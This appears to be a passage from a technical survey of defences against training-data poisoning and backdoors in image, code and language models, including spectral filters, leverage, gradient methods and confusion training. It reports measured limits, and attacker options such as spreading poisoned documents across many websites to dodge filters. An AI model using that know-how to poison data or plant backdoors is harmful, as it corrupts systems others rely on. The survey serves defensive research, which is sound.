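These are shares of tokens. The share of documents is the same only if clean documents are as long as poisoned ones on average.

The fourth column comes from the separation lemma of Tran and colleagues, which gives only a sufficient condition, so a filter might work at shorter distances. The last column is a better guide to where the filter would stop working, and is calculated on the assumption that clean documents vary little in the direction of the poison. The altered planes were about 4σ from the birds, so even a much more effective trigger would leave the first component unchanged.

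The same poison might still be visible in a direction where clean text varies very little. At this share, poisoned documents hardly affect the mean or covariance, so ordinary whitening is as good as robust whitening, and masking is not a concern. The 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, so the usual objection to full-rank leverage, that there are too few examples for the number of dimensions, doesn't apply either.

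Suppose the representations have 5,000 entries and the poisoned documents lie 30 standard deviations out in one minor direction. If clean text were normally distributed, its squared score distance would average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The poison would add 900, or nine standard deviations, so full-rank leverage would easily detect it. Real text is unlikely to be normally distributed, and a collection of 155 million documents will contain many strange ones. But the defender can tolerate some mistakes. Removing the top 0.01% would discard only 15,500 documents, and if those included 150 of the 250 poisoned ones, 100 would remain. This attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

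The bigger obstacle is probably the amount of computation. The defender would have to pretrain a model on the suspect data, compute representations for the whole collection, and then pretrain again. Grouping documents by source could help, as class labels do. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website with 10,000 others, they would make up 2.4% of that group, and the guaranteed distance would fall to 16σ. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the documents across many websites.

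Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. If an attacker uses 250 poisoned examples, they make up 20% of the smaller dataset and 0.25% of the larger one. A filter that works in a small experiment may therefore fail on a realistic dataset where the attack still succeeds.

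### Code models with a trigger

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi were the first to adapt the spectral-signature score to code, in 2020. Their models predicted a function's name from its body. They used two architectures that transformers have largely replaced: seq2seq, a recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq, which reads paths through the program's syntax tree. The triggers were lines of dead code, which never runs. A fixed trigger was the same line every time, and a grammatical trigger was generated at random from a set of rules.

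They summed the projections on several singular vectors because such triggers, unlike a single changed pixel, alter the structure of the code and may shift its representation in many directions. Using one vector gives the same ranking as one-component leverage. In several tests, the catch rate was low with one vector and rose sharply with more. Adding vectors did not always help, and they chose ten as a compromise between performance and the amount of computation.

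They also compared two kinds of representation. The encoder output summarises the whole function in one vector. Context vectors are weighted combinations of the input's representations, and there is one for each word of the predicted name. With context vectors, an example's score is the highest score among them. The table shows catch rates with ten singular vectors when every poisoned function had the same false name.

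| Model and language | Trigger | Encoder output, 1% poisoned | Context vectors, 1% poisoned | Encoder output, 5% poisoned | Context vectors, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | Fixed | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| seq2seq, Java | Grammatical | 3.9% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| seq2seq, Python | Fixed | 100% | 56.6% | 100% | 100% |
| seq2seq, Python | Grammatical | 99.8% | 35.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
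| code2seq, Java | Fixed | 0% | 64.5% | 17.6% | 96.9% |
| code2seq, Java | Grammatical | 0% | 34.2% | 6.0% | 96.0% |

The encoder output of code2seq is a plain average over all the paths, so its poor results are consistent with the concern about dilution. But there is no simple rule for choosing a representation. When the attacker instead put the word "new" in front of each poisoned function's correct name, and poisoned 5% of the Java data for seq2seq, scores from the encoder output caught 48% of the poisoned functions with a fixed trigger and 99% of those with a grammatical trigger. Scores from the context vectors caught almost 100% of those with a fixed trigger and 7% of those with a grammatical trigger.

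High catch rates did not always stop the attack. In the last row, the filter caught 96% of the poison at a 5% poisoning rate, but the attack succeeded 32% of the time after retraining. The training set contained about 490,000 clean functions and 25,800 poisoned ones, so the filter missed roughly 1,000 poisoned functions. If attacks depend on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found, a high catch rate can make a filter look more effective than it is.

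These attacks would have been easy to find without representations. About 25,800 functions were named "create entry", so a defender could have found them by counting repeated names. Le and colleagues' more recent experiments have the same weakness, because every poisoned example has the same one-sentence summary.

Those experiments used two transformer models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and showed how much the settings can matter. With a grammatical trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best combination reduced it to 4%. With 10% poisoned, even the best settings left it at 99%. Le and colleagues found the best settings by filtering the data with each combination, retraining the model, and testing it with the trigger, which a real defender doesn't know.

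They also found that the catch rate only weakly predicted whether an attack survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, at 0.76. They attribute some of the failures to ordinary properties of code that affect its representation. With CodeBERT, the poisoned functions that the filter missed were longer on average than those it caught, but with CodeT5 they were shorter.

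A small test on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters and 1% of the data poisoned, gave less encouraging results.

| Trigger | Attack success with 10 components | Attack success with 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (different for each function) | 25% | 12.5% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% |

The published figures imply that the filter caught between 91% and 96% of the poison in all six cases. For the grammatical trigger, the share of poison left in the data was the same with 10 and 50 components, so better filtering can't easily explain why the attack success rate halved. The attack success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests they come from only a few test cases.

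### Insecure code without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tests a harder attack on models that generate Python code from written descriptions. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the secure code with a version that does the same job but contains a vulnerability. The attack uses no trigger, and the poisoned examples share no single feature, since their vulnerabilities range from unsafe handling of user input to weak data protection.

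The training set had 1,200 examples, and the number of poisoned ones rose from 0 to 240 (20%) in steps of 60. The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. The spectral-signature filter flagged about 10% of the data each time, so flagging the same number of examples at random would have caught about 10% of the poison. The table gives the catch rate, with the F1-score in brackets, and the last column is calculated.

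| Poisoned share | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% (0.07) | 28% (0.19) | 8% (0.07) | 10% (0.07) |
| 10% | 5% (0.05) | 21% (0.21) | 8% (0.08) | 10% (0.10) |
| 15% | 5% (0.06) | 25% (0.31) | 6% (0.07) | 10% (0.12) |
| 20% | 2% (0.02) | 25% (0.34) | 12% (0.17) | 10% (0.13) |

Only CodeT5+ gave results clearly better than chance. Its F1-score rose with the amount of poison, but its catch rate did not.

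Activation clustering did no better. Its best F1-scores were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5, both with 20% of the data poisoned. At that rate, flagging every example would score 0.33. On clean data, one version of the method wrongly flagged 61% of the examples.

Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known unsafe patterns, performed best. It caught 35 of 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. When there were 240 poisoned examples, it caught 149 and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones. Semgrep doesn't use a neural network, so for this attack the code was more informative than the models' representations.

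The choice of representation may explain much of this gap. The spectral filter used the encoder output, and in these models the encoder reads only the description, which the attack doesn't change. Insecure code could affect that output only by changing the encoder's weights during training. A representation from the part of the model that writes the code might have worked better. The paper also doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code, so it is unclear how strongly they had learned the attack.

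Some evidence suggests that insecure code can be detected from gradients, which describe how training on an example would change a model's weights. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. For each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, they measured how similar its gradient was to those of the model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This similarity separated insecure from secure examples with an AUROC of 0.60 for a Qwen model and 0.87 for a Mistral model.

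This method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to compare against, whereas PCA leverage and the spectral-signature score need none. A defender who knows what kind of harm to look for can use that knowledge with this method, but not with an outlier score. The method is also fast enough for large datasets. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

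### Other filters for fine-tuning data

Zhao and colleagues also use singular values, but they decompose each example's gradient separately instead of decomposing a table of representations. Their method, GradSentry, takes the gradient of the language model's last layer, which turns hidden representations into word predictions. It finds the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum to get p_1 to p_16, and calculates

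−(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_16 log p_16) / log 16

This spectral entropy is close to 0 when one direction dominates the gradient and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions. The score of one example doesn't depend on the others, so poisoned examples can't mask one another, even when there are many. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in 16 tests on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned, and its average catch rate stayed at 100% as the poisoned share varied from 1% to 90%.

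Answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of this success. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction, so the gradient for a very short answer has few nonzero singular values. The tests used question-answering data, and the attack lengthened every poisoned answer by adding an invitation to click on a malicious link. If the entropy partly measures answer length, it could miss an attack that replaces one short answer with another.

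For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested CUBE, which clusters hidden representations, so it is closer to the filters considered here. It found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every test, so the representations did contain a strong signal. But its F1-scores were only 0.31 to 0.71, which implies that it also discarded 9% to 48% of the clean examples.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) also found a strong signal in hidden representations. Its method detects poisoned fine-tuning from differences in a model's hidden states on unlabelled prompts, and achieved an AUROC of 1.0 when 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. It tests the model as a whole, so it can't identify which examples to remove.

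Filters that analyse text with a separate model have much less signal to detect, because that model has never learned the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems and tried three text anomaly detectors, each set to flag 2% of the data. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal, relevant training data.

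Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, applied a spectral filter to in-context examples, the worked examples in a prompt that show a language model what to do. They altered tweets about a respiratory virus by swapping in synonyms or inserting "not". They then converted the tweets to vectors with MiniLM, a small separate encoder, and flagged those with the largest projections on the first singular vector. The filter therefore scored MiniLM's representations, not those of the model under attack.

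The results provide almost no evidence about whether the filter works. It flagged 874 of 50,285 tweets whether 25% or 100% of them were poisoned, because the cut-off was a fixed percentage. The reported detection rate of 7% at the lowest poisoned share is 874 divided by the number of poisoned tweets, which is correct only if every flagged tweet was poisoned. According to the paper, a placeholder function simulated the language model's predictions.

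### What researchers have not tried with leverage

The code experiments come closest to testing multi-component leverage, but they score examples by the sum of squared projections instead. Leverage should do better than this sum if ordinary differences such as code length dominate the leading components, and worse if the poison dominates them. The published catch rates don't show which case is more common. Robust whitening, the most reliable method on images, also appears to be untested on the fine-tuning data of a large language model.

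Leverage could also be applied to gradients. The method that Reddy and colleagues simplified, LoRIF, multiplies the gradients of two examples together with the inverse of a matrix H that describes the curvature of the loss:

gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ

In linear regression with squared error, comparing an example with itself in this way gives h_i × e_i², where h_i is the example's leverage and e_i is its prediction error. This score would be high for an example that is both unusual and badly predicted, and computing it doesn't require known harmful outputs. Reddy and colleagues left out H because they only needed to rank examples, but leaving it out can change the ranking.

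A first test on representations would take little work. Le and colleagues have published their code and datasets, and dividing each squared projection by the square of its singular value would turn their score into PCA leverage. The test should vary both the number and the share of poisoned examples, and give those examples different outputs so that counting duplicates would not find them.

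## Can any outlier score tell poison from unusual honest data?

Every score considered so far depends on poisoned examples being unusual and unusual examples being poisoned. Neither is true in general, because some poisoned examples are hardly unusual and some honest examples are more unusual than the poisoned ones. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes filtering out anomalous-looking training examples as a dominant defence before training, so these assumptions matter well beyond PCA leverage.

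### Honest examples with high leverage

An honest example can have high leverage because it belongs to a rare subgroup, is an odd but correct picture, or was given the wrong label by mistake. Removing a mislabelled picture does little harm, but removing a whole subgroup may leave the new model unable to recognise it.

Suppose the 5,000 real pictures labelled "bird" include 50 penguins, and the network represents them almost identically to one another and far from other birds. An attacker adds the 500 altered planes. By the earlier calculation, each example in a tight, distant group of m among n examples has leverage of about 1/m − 1/n on the component the group creates. Only the size of the group matters, so each penguin has about eleven times the leverage of each plane. If the defender keeps five components and both groups have average leverage on the other three, the penguins average 22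 times the mean leverage and the planes 2.6 times. A threshold of four times the mean would discard the penguins and keep the planes.

The spectral-signature score has the opposite bias. At equal distances, the 500 planes add about nine times as much variance as the 50 penguins, so the first component would point towards the planes. If the group sizes were swapped, it would point towards the penguins. Robust whitening doesn't solve this problem, because the penguins are also far from typical birds after whitening.

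### What filtering costs minority groups

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this effect on two image collections. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and its rarest group is water birds on land. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the model sorts into blond and not blond, and its rarest group is blond men. They tested EPIC, a filter that removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. EPIC uses a different signal from PCA leverage but relies on the same assumption about outliers.

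EPIC removed images from the rarest honest group at about the same rate as poison, and from common groups much less often. To find out how much losing the rare images hurt accuracy, the researchers also ran a version of EPIC that could not remove images from rare groups. The table shows the model's accuracy on its worst group under each version.

| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, rare groups protected | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary filter | Overall accuracy, rare groups protected | Overall accuracy, ordinary filter |
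|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and only the CelebA gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In that test, the damage did not show in overall accuracy. The backdoor almost never worked with either version of the filter, so discarding the blond men did not make the model any safer.

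The same paper has evidence closer to PCA leverage. GEORGE, a method for helping minority groups, clusters the representations within each class and treats small clusters as neglected groups that need more weight in training. On poisoned Waterbirds data, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisoned images, 93.4% of the water birds on land and 12.5% of the common groups. A filter that discarded this cluster would remove nearly all the poisoned images, along with almost the entire minority group.

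The confusion also helps the attacker. Another method for helping minorities gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. On CelebA, it gave extra weight to almost all the poison, and the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the group given extra weight. Combining a poison filter with a minority method didn't solve the problem, because a strict filter removed the minority and a lenient one left poison for the minority method to amplify.

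*RPP* points out that existing defences implicitly assume balanced training sets, which are rare in practice. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes looking for abnormal examples within each sensitive subgroup of each class. Its method removes a suspect set from one subgroup at a time, retrains, and checks the result on clean validation data. In the bird example, comparing penguins only with other penguins would remove most of their leverage. But the defender would need to know which subgroup each example belongs to, and there may be too few penguins to estimate their principal components.

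### Poison that does not stand out

In the comparison described earlier, Qi and colleagues also tested poison designed not to separate from clean data, which cut the spectral-signature catch rate to 10–13%. They still found a measurable difference between the poisoned and clean data, and large numbers of such poisoned examples became detectable again.

Poison can also fail to stand out because the network has learned to accept it. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes 3% of the labels and leaves every training image untouched. They scored each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label, then repeated the test in three sets of representations. For an attack that makes the network see dogs as cats, the results were:

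| Source of the representations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The statistic was the same each time, so the failure in the first row came from the representations. DINOv2 still represents a mislabelled dog as a dog, but the poisoned network has learned to represent it more like a cat. The training images contain no trigger, so the network probably has little to amplify. Better whitening or a different number of components may not recover what training has removed.

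SPECTRE reduced the success rate of the truck-to-deer version of this attack to about 1%, but it deleted 20% of every class to do so. Dey and Islam got a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy while deleting only 6% of the data. They used DINOv2 to compare each image with the average of its class. On three harder pairs of classes, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Their method assumes that a poisoned image has the wrong label and that the picture shows the right one, so it would probably miss poisoned images with correct labels.

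### The argument that a backdoor is just another feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that these failures reflect a problem with the task itself. (Mądry, a coauthor, also worked on the original spectral-signature paper.) Robust statistics can identify outliers because it assumes something about honest data, for example that they are roughly normally distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, the paper argues, a trigger is just a feature that some of the images contain, like fur or a blue sky.

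In their first example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. An honest collection could plausibly include some cats wearing hats, and it could teach a model the same thing.

In the second case, nobody altered the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could exploit either feature without poisoning anything. If an honest dataset and a poisoned one can be identical, no algorithm that uses only the data can distinguish them.

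It follows that every defence makes an assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups:

- Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples separate in the representation.
- Methods that reconstruct the trigger often assume that it is small or has a particular form.
- Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks with correct labels can violate this.
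- Some methods with mathematical guarantees assume that a model can do well using only features found in more examples than the attacker controls. Real models also need rare features.

Despite this argument, a detector could still work under assumptions that usually hold. Most of the triggers in the experiments described earlier looked nothing like something that could plausibly appear in honest pictures, such as a hat. A defender may also have information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each picture. If a natural feature determines a model's output as completely as a planted one would, the defender may want to know about it anyway.

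Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on the attacker. Suppose a backdoor responds to a complicated rule rather than a fixed pattern, and the model learns the rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can then learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggering or not, so it doesn't show how to find the poisoned examples in the first place.

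### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues replace the assumption that poison is unusual with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output for the correct training label on examples with a given feature, when exactly k of its training examples have that feature and the tested example is not among them. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

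s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Before poisoning, the model shouldn't respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. If an attack with p poisoned examples works, g(p) is high, so the output must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature of the same size were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the researchers see no reason why a defence should flag the weaker feature first.

Measuring strength directly would require knowing which examples contain the trigger. The method gets round this in four steps:

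1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For every image, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from which training images they saw. The weights form a table showing how much each training image helps the model with every other image.
3. Search for a group of images that help one another unusually strongly. An exact search is impractical, so the method starts from a random group and keeps swapping images in and out while this improves the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
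4. Score each image by how often it ends up in these groups, giving more weight to small groups, and remove the top 10%.

In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the scores had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.96. The next table shows how often the retrained networks correctly classified images containing the trigger.

| Attack | Share of training set poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
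|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, test 1 | 1.5% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| False labels, test 2 | 5% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| False labels, test 3 | 1.5% | 50% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| False labels, test 4 | 5% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 1.5% | 76% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 5% | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, no distortion | 5% | 72% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
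| Correct labels, no distortion | 10% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Only this method worked in every test, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight. Removing so many images also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean.

The assumption failed at first in test 2. Half the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough to install the backdoor fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers checked the assumption using the true list of poisoned images, the AUROC was only 0.61. It rose to 0.99 when they trained each network on 30% of the data instead. The output must rise steeply at some number of poisoned images, but not necessarily at the number the method uses. Khaddaj and colleagues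 diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned images, but a defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which was right.

Rare subgroups are still at risk of being removed. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because one extra picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. The method would also remove 10% of a clean dataset.

### Training the model so that poison reveals itself

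The proactive approach of Qi and colleagues changes the training instead of the score. They argue that the defender controls training and can use it to force a difference between poisoned and clean examples. Their method, confusion training, makes a network forget what honest images look like while leaving the backdoor intact:

1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect images and trusted images with random wrong labels. Give the trusted images more weight, and draw new wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them.
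3. Discard the suspect images that the network now fits worst, which are probably clean, and repeat. The poisoned share of the remaining images rises each time.
4. Flag the images whose labels the final network still predicts correctly, but only in classes that appear to contain two groups.

The wrong labels destroy the link between feathers and "bird", but the link between the grey pixel and "bird" survives because no trusted image contains the trigger. A correct prediction is therefore evidence of poisoning here, although it normally suggests that an example is honest.

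The table compares confusion training with the spectral-signature filter on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the results after Qi and colleagues reduced the trusted set from 2,000 images to 250.

| Attack | Spectral signatures: poison caught | Spectral signatures: clean lost | Confusion training: poison caught | Confusion training: clean lost | Clean lost with 250 trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
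| BadNet | 100% | 4.2% | 100% | 1.0% | 14.4% |
| Trojan | 18.0% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| CL (correct labels) | 58.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 13.7% |
| Dynamic | 68.0% | 4.3% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 15.8% |
| WaNet | 87.2% | 48.0% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 10.8% |
| TaCT | 25.3% | 4.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 16.8% |
| No attack | – | 15.0% | – | 2.2% | 12.5% |

Confusion training also caught 96% of the poison in each of two attacks designed to avoid separation. After retraining, no attack on CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs succeeded more than 4% of the time. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, the method caught at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and discarded only 0.1% of the clean images. The filtering network can be small. After one such network filtered ImageNet, a much larger model trained on the remaining data reached 81% accuracy and never responded to the trigger.

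Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor after losing the ordinary features, and that the trusted images resemble the honest ones. When the trigger was a rotation of the whole image, which adds no foreign pattern, the catch rate fell to 84%. The method worked reliably on only two of the four network types tested, and Qi and colleagues do not guarantee that it will work against future attacks.

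### Comparing each example with trusted ones

*SCR* retested confusion training in November 2026 with 30 trusted images per class. The method caught an average of 80% of the poison on CIFAR-10, 62% on CIFAR-100 and 87% on Tiny ImageNet, but it missed at least one attack completely on each dataset. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who caught at least 84% of the poison in every CIFAR-10 attack with only 250 trusted images in total. The two papers used different attack settings, and the method seems sensitive to how it is trained.

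*SCR*'s own detector goes back to ordinary representations, but first subtracts from each suspect image the closest match it can make from a weighted average of trusted images in the same class. An honest image of a bird in an unusual pose may resemble a mixture of two trusted bird images, so little remains after the subtraction. The detector then looks for a shift that many of the remainders share, selects classes where this shift is unusually large, and flags images that lie far along it. It caught at least 98% of the poison in every test and removed nothing from the three clean datasets.

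A plain outlier score can miss poisoned images because an honest image can differ from the trusted ones just as much. Poisoned images tend to differ in the same way, however, and when the researchers ranked images by the size of the remainder, ignoring its direction, the average catch rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. Honest images in a class can share a shift too, so when the researchers filtered every class instead of only selected ones, the detector discarded 47% to 63% of the clean images.

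Even with the full method, the retrained network was 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate on the attacked class than one trained after removing only the poison. This loss was not visible in overall accuracy.

Trusted images help only if they cover the honest data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect small trusted sets to contain too few minority examples, so methods that rely on these sets may still discard minority examples as poison. If a subgroup makes up 1% of a class, 30 images chosen at random from that class have a 74% chance of including none of its members. If the trusted bird images include no penguins, penguins will all differ from the trusted images in the same way, just as poisoned images do. Defenders can add penguins to the trusted set, but only if they know the class contains them.
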